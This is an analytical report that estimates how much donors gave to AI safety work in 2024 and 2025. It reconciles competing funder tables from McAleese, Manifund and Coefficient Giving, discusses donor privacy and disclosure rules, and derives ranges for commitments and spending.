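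Some rich people give through a limited liability company (LLC), which, unlike a private foundation, doesn't have to publish a list of its grants. Unless the donor or recipient announces a gift, it shows up only in the recipient's income. Anthropic chose this form for its Public Benefit Fund "to give adjustability between different forms of giving", according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). We know the fund holds 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, because Anthropic had to file a prospectus before selling shares to the public. A family's private LLC would have no such filing. The $74 billion doesn't belong in a philanthropic total, since it is a company's money and Anthropic has given no timetable for distributing it.

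Whether a political donor is named depends largely on the kind of group that receives the gift. A super PAC, a US committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, has to report its donors, usually with their employers. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave that sum to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards. An advocacy nonprofit generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly, and since 2020 most such groups haven't had to name them to the IRS either. If the nonprofit then gives to a super PAC, the PAC's report lists the nonprofit but usually not the nonprofit's own donors.

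Most tallies leave out both kinds of political gift. A broader total that includes policy work could reasonably list Amodei's $1 million on a separate line. It should leave out the $40 million that Anthropic gave in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, because that is company spending.

A private client of an adviser can use any of these routes. Longview Philanthropy says its clients pay through arrangements such as foundations and donor-advised funds, and that the recipient signs a letter confirming the money arrived. Longview therefore has a good record of each gift, but outsiders see only its overall totals. If the client pays through a US foundation, the grant will also appear in that foundation's tax return, probably without any mention of Longview.

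### The advisers' totals

According to Manifund, Longview directed $60 million in 2025, part of it through a private fund for work on advanced AI. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the fund raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, an average of about $617,000 each. Longview offers the report on those grants to people thinking of giving more than $100,000, so other readers can't see who the recipients were. The fund's payments equal less than a fifth of the $60 million, so most of the money probably came directly from clients or from Longview's other funds, or was paid out in the last months of the year.

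Longview's running total of funding for reducing AI risk is harder to interpret. Its rise from $89 million to $266 million implies that $177 million was added in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as in all of 2025. Manifund doubled this increase to estimate funding for a full year.

But the older figures seem inconsistent. Manifund also reports that the $60 million for 2025 was more than twice the 2024 figure. If Longview directed $28 million in 2024, those two years would account for $88 million of the $89 million, leaving only $1 million for 2018 to 2023, which is hard to believe. Perhaps the $60 million includes causes other than AI, or the running total was out of date at the end of 2025 and some of the $177 million is older giving that Longview added late. Either way, it would be a mistake to enter $177 million as payments made in the first half of 2026.

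Coefficient Giving was advising over 20 individual donors to AI safety in October 2025. It typically advises donors on their own giving instead of pooling their money, so no fund's accounts would show a total. It also offers to put donors in touch with Longview and AISTOF, so the same donor could contribute to all three organisations' figures.

AISTOF does pool its donors' money, but some of the people behind its $30 million may be donors whom compilers already know.

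### Gifts by staff of AI companies

The newest group of possible donors is the staff of AI companies, especially Anthropic, whose shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and Canelakes reports from the company's filings that about half of them take part in a programme for donating shares.

So far there is very little to count. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard, and nobody has published a figure for how much staff money has reached AI safety organisations. Adam Nash runs Daffy, which provides donor-advised funds and works with Anthropic. He says that people in AI "are giving now", and he may well be right, but he gave no amount, and his company has an interest in such gifts.

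Political giving is better documented because of disclosure rules. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI employees sided politically with Anthropic over their own boss. The disclosure records don't show what the same people gave to research groups.

The company's matching scheme will complicate the count when the shares do move. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each that a newer employee pledges. If an employee gave $100,000 through a donor-advised fund and the company matched it three to one, a research group that received the full amount would record $400,000 from the fund's sponsor, though only $100,000 was the employee's own money. To exclude company money from the total, a compiler would need to know the match rate, which neither the sponsor's return nor the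 recipient's would normally show.

The company's own accounts also provide some evidence. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes a non-cash expense for charitable giving in the figures Anthropic showed to prospective investors. An expense like that covers gifts to every cause, so it doesn't show how much is for AI safety.

Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at the share price from the latest private funding round. A month later, at the price of the public offering, the same pledge was worth $112 billion. The higher share price alone accounted for the increase of more than $30 billion.

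The prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing and recipients open, so for now they add nothing to any year's total. The founders could give through charities, foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles, so any gifts they make may be hard to trace. Not all of the money will go to AI safety, as at least one founder plans to give to a US government savings programme for children, according to the Treasury secretary.

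### Reasons for privacy, and for names

Coefficient Giving makes the political argument most clearly, though it is arguing for different donors, not secret ones. It says a policy group's funders affect how people see the group, so a right-of-centre group benefits from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and a group working on European policy benefits from recognisably European ones. By the same reasoning, a group has a motive to keep quiet about a donor who doesn't fit.

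Some donors fear for their safety. In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their main donors' names, which the state was supposed to keep confidential. The two conservative charities that sued argued that their supporters had faced threats and harassment. California replied that it needed the names to police fraud. Donors with large cryptocurrency fortunes may have an extra reason to worry, since thieves who force them to hand over a password can take the money immediately.

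Other donors stay anonymous because they don't want to receive hundreds of proposals. When Open Philanthropy invited applications for AI governance work in 2024, it got so many that it had to raise its bar within months, even though it had staff to read them. Applicants could let it share their proposals with the other philanthropists it advised, who could then read them without revealing themselves to every applicant.

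There is also a good case for more openness. In the same announcement, Open Philanthropy asked other donors to get in touch, partly so that it could understand who was funding what. Manifund makes every grant on its platform public. Names also help outsiders check for conflicts of interest. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit so as not to profit personally, but because the nonprofit is undisclosed, outsiders have to take their word for how it uses the shares. Possible conflicts will also arise when Anthropic's staff fund research that evaluates Anthropic's models.

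Most of the reasons for privacy apply much more to names than to amounts. An adviser could publish the total its clients gave to AI safety each year without exposing any of them, unless it had so few clients that readers could guess who they were.

### Putting limits on the missing amount

One method starts from the advisers. Coefficient Giving hasn't said how much its outside donors gave to AI safety in 2025, but its other figures allow a rough range:

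| Assumption about Coefficient's outside donors | AI safety giving in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 20 donors give $250,000 each, the least for which Coefficient offers its service | $5M |
| AI safety's share of their giving is the same as its share of everything Coefficient directed, about 35% | $70M |
| All the outside money that Coefficient directed, for every cause, went to AI safety | $200M |

The first and last rows are extremes. The middle row is the most plausible, since Open Philanthropy expected its outside donors to give more than $50 million to reducing AI risk in 2024. It is still a guess, because these donors may care much more or much less about AI than Good Ventures does.

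Some of that $70 million may already be in Longview's figure, and some may be in Coefficient's own total of $351 million, depending on what that total covers. Adding up adviser totals is therefore likely to count some money twice. It also leaves out everyone who gives without an adviser.

A second method uses the recipients' accounts:

**unexplained gifts = contributions received − government and company gifts − grants from known funders**

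Missing one grant can easily make the share from unnamed donors look too large. If a compiler counts only Open Philanthropy's main grant to the Center for AI Safety, 23% of the contributions on the center's 2022 return are unexplained. Also counting Open Philanthropy's smaller grant for a fellowship and prizes probably reduces that to about 1%, so nearly all the apparently hidden money would have come from the best-documented funder in the field.

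The estimate of how much comes from unnamed donors tends to be too high when the compiler's list of grants is incomplete. It also includes small gifts from ordinary supporters who aren't trying to stay anonymous.

Multi-year grants can push the result in either direction. Suppose that a foundation unconditionally promises a group $9 million, payable over three years, and that an unnamed donor gives the group $2 million in the second year. The group records the whole promise at the start, as accounting rules require. (This ignores the small discount for later payments.)

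| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions in the accounts | $9M | $2M | $0 | $11M |
| Foundation's payments | $3M | $3M | $3M | $9M |
| Apparently unexplained | $6M | −$1M | −$3M | $2M |
| Really from the unnamed donor | $0 | $2M | $0 | $2M |

The method shows $6 million from unnamed donors in a year when they gave nothing, and a negative amount in the year of the real gift. Its total is correct only over the full three years. A compiler should either add up several years or date each grant by when the recipient recorded it.

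Few organisations publish enough to total the gifts from unnamed donors directly, so a compiler would have to scale up from a sample, and one large gift can then dominate the result. If ten groups each received $5 million, a tenth of it from unnamed donors, applying that 10% to a field with $200 million of income would give $20 million. Adding MIRI's real figures for 2021, which include one large anonymous gift, would raise the unnamed share to 27% and the estimate for the field to $54 million, assuming the rest of MIRI's contributions came from named donors. Using MIRI's 2022 accounts instead would remove the gift and most of the difference. Listing a gift that large separately and scaling up only the rest would be safer.

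A sample of tax returns also over-represents established US charities. If private donors favour new advocacy groups or projects abroad, the sample will understate their giving.

The third method is to ask organisations how much of their income came from donors who don't publish their grants. A survey can reach groups that file no public accounts, and they can answer without naming anyone. But the groups with the most private money may be the least willing to reply. If 60 of 100 groups with equal incomes reply and report an average of 10%, but the average for the other 40 is 30%, the survey result is 10% when the true share is 18%. Even a willing organisation may not know its own share, because a donor-advised fund can pass on a gift without telling the recipient who recommended it.

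## Why do totals for the same year differ, and what is a defensible figure for 2025?

Totals for 2024 include $111 million, $189 million, and a range of $450–750 million, the top of which is nearly seven times the smallest figure. The difference between the first two is easy to trace because both come from lists with a row for each funder. The range comes only from a ratio in an appeal for donors, so part of the gap can't be explained.

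### Two tables for 2024

McAleese posted the $111 million count under his overview in January 2025, using grant data for the year. A reader had already posted a table there totalling $189 million, much of it projected from earlier years. Neither table counts only philanthropic money, so the items below are grouped by funding source.

| 2024 | Reader's table | McAleese's count |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $80M | $63.6M |
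| Jaan Tallinn, or the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $20M | $13.2M |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | $30M | $5M |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | $2M | $4M |
| Smaller philanthropic items | $2M | $2.5M |
| **Philanthropy** | **$134M** | **$88.3M** |
| AI companies | $30M | $9.9M |
| Governments | $25M | $10M |
| AI Safety Fund (companies and foundations) | not listed | $3M |
| **Everything** | **$189M** | **$111.2M** |

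About $32 million of the $78 million difference doesn't belong in a philanthropic total. The reader included $30 million for safety teams inside AI companies and $20 million for a British government taskforce, but said they did not know how many years the government's £100 million would cover.

Another $25 million of the difference comes from FLI, whose grants the two compilers estimated differently. The reader assumed that FLI could get $300 million from its 2021 cryptocurrency gift and spread that over ten years, which gives $30 million a year. McAleese estimated $5 million from the programmes FLI had announced in 2024. A comment under the reader's table predicted that FLI would give far less than $30 million, which was right if McAleese's estimate is even roughly correct.

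Open Philanthropy accounts for $16 million of the gap, which is the difference between a projection and the grants McAleese found. Tallinn's row accounts for another $7 million, mainly because McAleese counted only the AI part of SFF's main round. The LTFF row reduces the gap by $2 million because the reader left out the money the fund got from Open Philanthropy. Smaller items account for the remaining half a million.

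### From $88 million towards $450 million

The third figure comes from Coefficient Giving, which put climate philanthropy ($9–15 billion in 2023) at about 20 times the AI total for 2024. That implies an AI total of roughly $450–750 million, and even the lower end is five times the sum of McAleese's philanthropic items.

Adding what he missed or excluded closes a good part of the gap:

| Step | Amount | Reason for the difference |
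|---|---|---|
| McAleese's philanthropic items | $88M | |
| Use Coefficient's own figure, $168M | +$104M | Scope, and late or missing grants |
| Donors whom Coefficient advises | +$50M | Private donors |
| Longview Philanthropy | up to +$30M | Funder not listed |
| Macroscopic | up to +$30M | Funder not listed |
| SFF | +$22M | A missing round ($18M) and scope ($4M) |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | +$10M | Funder not listed |
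| **Total so far** | **about $335M** | |

Some of these amounts are better supported than others. The $104 million is the difference between two published figures, but the comparison of grant databases showed that it is unknown how much of that difference comes from scope and how much from missing records. The $50 million is what Open Philanthropy expected its outside donors to give that year. Longview's $30 million is inferred from a statement that its 2025 figure was more than double its 2024 figure. The table reuses the 2025 amount for Macroscopic, and for AISTOF it takes a third of the $30 million that the fund raised over three years. For SFF, it applies the AI share of the 2025 round (86%) to the $41 million on the fund's 2024 chart.

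The steps can overcount, because they would include a client of both Coefficient and Longview twice. Even so, $115 million remains unexplained at the bottom of the climate range and $415 million at the top.

Policy grants could explain part of the gap, because Coefficient's $168 million may omit them, while the climate comparison covers AI safety and security as a whole. Large foundations outside the usual list could explain more of it, if Coefficient counted them. The choice between counting commitments and counting payments could also contribute, but outsiders can't work out how much, because Coefficient didn't say which it used or publish the total behind the ratio.

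The ratio is also a round number. If the true ratio were 25, the lower climate figure would imply $360 million, and the totals would nearly agree.

Two statements by Coefficient cast doubt on the upper end. In the same appeal, it describes itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding". Its $168 million would be 37% of a $450 million field but only 22% of a $750 million one, and 22% does not seem concentrated. In its 2024 call for AI governance proposals, it guessed that all philanthropy aimed at catastrophic risk from AI was probably under $200 million a year. For that guess to fit with a $750 million total, "safety and security" would have to be a much wider category than catastrophic risk. A 2024 total of $300–450 million seems more likely, using the wide scope and counting commitments.

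### Adding up Manifund's table for 2025

For 2025 there is a better starting point, because Manifund's bulletin covers several of the funders that McAleese left out. Its figures have changed between editions:

| Given in 2025 | July 2026 edition | November 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $409M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $60M |
| SFF | $35M | $35M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $30M |
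| AISTOF | $10M (rough guess) | about $15M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $10M |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M |
| LTFF | $3M (rough guess) | $1.2M |
| OpenAI Foundation, BlueDot Impact, Lightcone Commons | $0 | $0 |
| Astralis Foundation, GTR AI Safety Fund | no row | blank |
| **Sum** | **$554M** | **$566M** |

The July figures for AISTOF and the LTFF were guesses at a typical year's giving, not counts of 2025 grants. Without them, the July sum is $541 million.

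Manifund entered zero for BlueDot because its published list showed only 17 grants in 2025, worth $9,516 in total. The blanks for Astralis and GTR mean that their giving is unknown.

FLI has no row either, but its grants, which total $7.08 million, appear elsewhere in the bulletin. They include $1 million to HITRECORD, an online media company, a grant that would count only under a wide definition of AI safety. Including FLI, the November sum is $573 million.

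These rows do not all measure the same thing. Coefficient's figure is the sum of its dated grants, SFF's is the sum of its recommendations, and Longview's is the amount it "directed". The Schmidt Sciences figure comes from a February 2025 announcement of 27 research projects. Manifund left out a second group of 21 Schmidt projects because university announcements date them to early 2026 and nobody has published their cost. The $573 million is closest to a total of commitments, so it makes sense to correct it on that basis first.

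### Correcting the commitments

The largest correction is to the largest row, Coefficient Giving's. Coefficient says it committed $351 million, which is $58 million less than the sum of the two grant lists that Manifund used. It counts its biosecurity grants ($65 million that year) separately, so any that appear in the broader fund's list should be removed. But if the $351 million excludes AI policy, some of the $58 million should be kept. The middle estimate below uses Coefficient's figure, and the high estimate uses the lists.

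Removing grants for other causes lowers the figure in SFF's row from $35 million to about $30 million. About $10 million of that is pledges to match money from other donors. The low estimate excludes these pledges, on the assumption that no recipient raised the money needed to receive the match.

The figure for Macroscopic may need a similar cut, because the funder also supports animal welfare and what it calls reason and democracy. Manifund's $100 million for Macroscopic in 2026 is the most the funder plans to give across all its areas. If the 2025 figure also covers all areas, the AI part could be well below $30 million, so the low estimate counts half of the $30 million.

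Transfers between funders affect the totals much less. The middle and high estimates subtract only the known overlap of $1.75 million, while the low estimate subtracts all $22 million from AISTOF, Manifund and the LTFF.

Some chains of funders don't affect this total. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names the Center for Security and Emerging Technology among FAR.AI's main supporters in 2025, along with Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. The centre has itself received money from Good Ventures Foundation, but it has no row in Manifund's table, so its grant to FAR.AI can't be counted twice there. It could be counted twice in a total that combined recipients' fundraising announcements with funders' grants.

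Giving by missing donors is the hardest part to estimate. A plausible guess is that the donors Coefficient advises gave $70 million to AI safety. The middle estimate adds $35 million of this, assuming the other half is already counted in Longview's row or Coefficient's own total. It also adds $15 million for Astralis, half of the roughly $30 million that Astralis raised and granted in its first 18 months. The high estimate adds the full $70 million and $30 million, plus $20 million for unreported direct gifts, a little more than the $15.6 million one anonymous donor gave to MIRI in 2021. The low estimate adds nothing, assuming the listed rows already include whatever the advised donors gave and Astralis made its grants later.

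Many smaller gifts are also missing. The Packard Foundation's grant page *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from different countries. The foundation filed that grant under "Special Initiatives" and the next year's under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", so a search by category would find neither. But it would take more than 160 such grants to add $50 million. Halcyon Futures, which makes seed grants of up to $3 million to new nonprofits, could matter more, but it has published no yearly total.

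| Committed in 2025 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | $351M | $409M |
| Other listed funders, with FLI | $134M | $159M | $159M |
| Transfers between funders | −$22M | −$2M | −$2M |
| Missing donors | $0 | $50M | $120M |
| **Total** | **$463M** | **$558M** | **$686M** |

Donors probably committed between $460 million and $690 million to AI safety in 2025, under the wide scope. The true total would be at either end of this range only if every assumption were wrong in the same direction.

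The middle figure is within 3% of the uncorrected $573 million, mostly by luck. The corrections to Coefficient and SFF remove $63 million, and the guess about missing donors adds $50 million. A compiler who made only those corrections would get about $510 million, and one who only added the missing donors would get $623 million.

The figure for Longview Philanthropy stays at $60 million in all three columns because there are no public reports on Longview's private funds to correct it with.

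### From commitments to spending

Organisations spent less than this in 2025, because many of the grants were for two or three years and some arrived late in the year. A rough way to estimate spending is to spread each year's commitments evenly over an assumed grant length, starting with the year of approval. The estimate for 2025 then includes part of the money committed in earlier years.

| | Low | Middle | High |
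|---|---|---|---|
| Committed in 2025 | $463M | $558M | $686M |
| Committed in 2024 | $193M | $335M | $335M |
| Committed in 2023 | $80M | $140M | not used |
| Assumed length of a grant | 3 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| **Spent in 2025** | **$245M** | **$344M** | **$510M** |

For 2024, the low column is the sum of McAleese's philanthropic items, with his figure for Coefficient replaced by Coefficient's own. The other columns use the fuller total of $335 million. For 2023, the low column includes only the $80 million that McAleese found for the three main funders. The middle column is halfway between that and $200 million, Open Philanthropy's ceiling for a year's giving on catastrophic AI risk.

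A uniform three-year term is too long for the many grants that last only a year, but it is a reasonable middle assumption because recipients tend to spend slowly at first. It can even count money too early. For example, it assigns $9.6 million of Coefficient's September 2025 grant to FAR.AI to 2025, three times as much as spreading the grant by month would.

Staff numbers offer a separate check. Employing the 1,100 people in McAleese's headcount, which includes company staff, would cost between $220 million and $358 million at $200,000 to $325,000 each. The four research organisations whose 2024 accounts appeared earlier spent 70% of the contributions they recorded. Applying that share to $558 million would give about $390 million, but four organisations are a poor sample, and two of them were drawing on reserves.

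A defensible range for spending is therefore $250–510 million. The true figure seems more likely to be in the lower half, because the high end would mean that each of McAleese's 1,100 people cost over $460,000 a year.

### Are there newer totals?

The November edition of the bulletin appears to be the newest published list of 2025 giving by funder. Manifund's database, Trace, covers more grants, but the total in *Announcing Trace* combines all years. Trace also isn't an independent check on the bulletin, because the bulletin takes its AISTOF figure from Trace.

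*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, July 2026) models how much money from new AI fortunes might reach "strict AI safety" and how much the field could use. Its starting figure for 2025 is $0.22 billion, less than half the low estimate of commitments above.

A difference in scope would be enough to explain that. Coefficient's narrow figure for 2025, which covers only technical safety, is $157 million, or 45% of its wide figure. If the same proportion held for everyone else, the middle estimate of $558 million would fall to about $250 million, and the matching figure for spending would be about $154 million. The $220 million figure lies between those two amounts.

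### Which assumption moves the result most?

Starting from the middle estimate of $558 million committed, and changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Count only technical safety, at Coefficient's proportion | −$308M |
| Count estimated spending instead of commitments | −$214M |
| Missing donors gave nothing, or gave $120M | −$50M or +$70M |
| Use Coefficient's public grant lists | +$58M |
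| Drop SFF's matching pledges and half of Macroscopic | −$25M |
| Treat AISTOF, Manifund and the LTFF entirely as repeats | −$20M |

Scope matters most, although the $308 million is rough because other funders may not divide their money as Coefficient does. For example, SFF's AI grants include a good deal of advocacy and journalism, while all of the Schmidt Sciences money went to research projects. Within the wide scope, the choice between commitments and spending makes the biggest difference, followed by the assumed length of a grant. Assuming two years instead of three raises the middle estimate of spending from $344 million to about $447 million, a bigger change than any plausible error in netting.

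Mixing scopes can introduce a larger error than any of these corrections removes. PierreChuzeville compares the $0.22 billion with a modelled target of $6.84 billion for 2028, which is 31 times as much. The target is a scenario, not a forecast. Starting from $558 million instead would give a multiple of 12, but that would compare wide safety funding in 2025 with strict safety funding in 2028.
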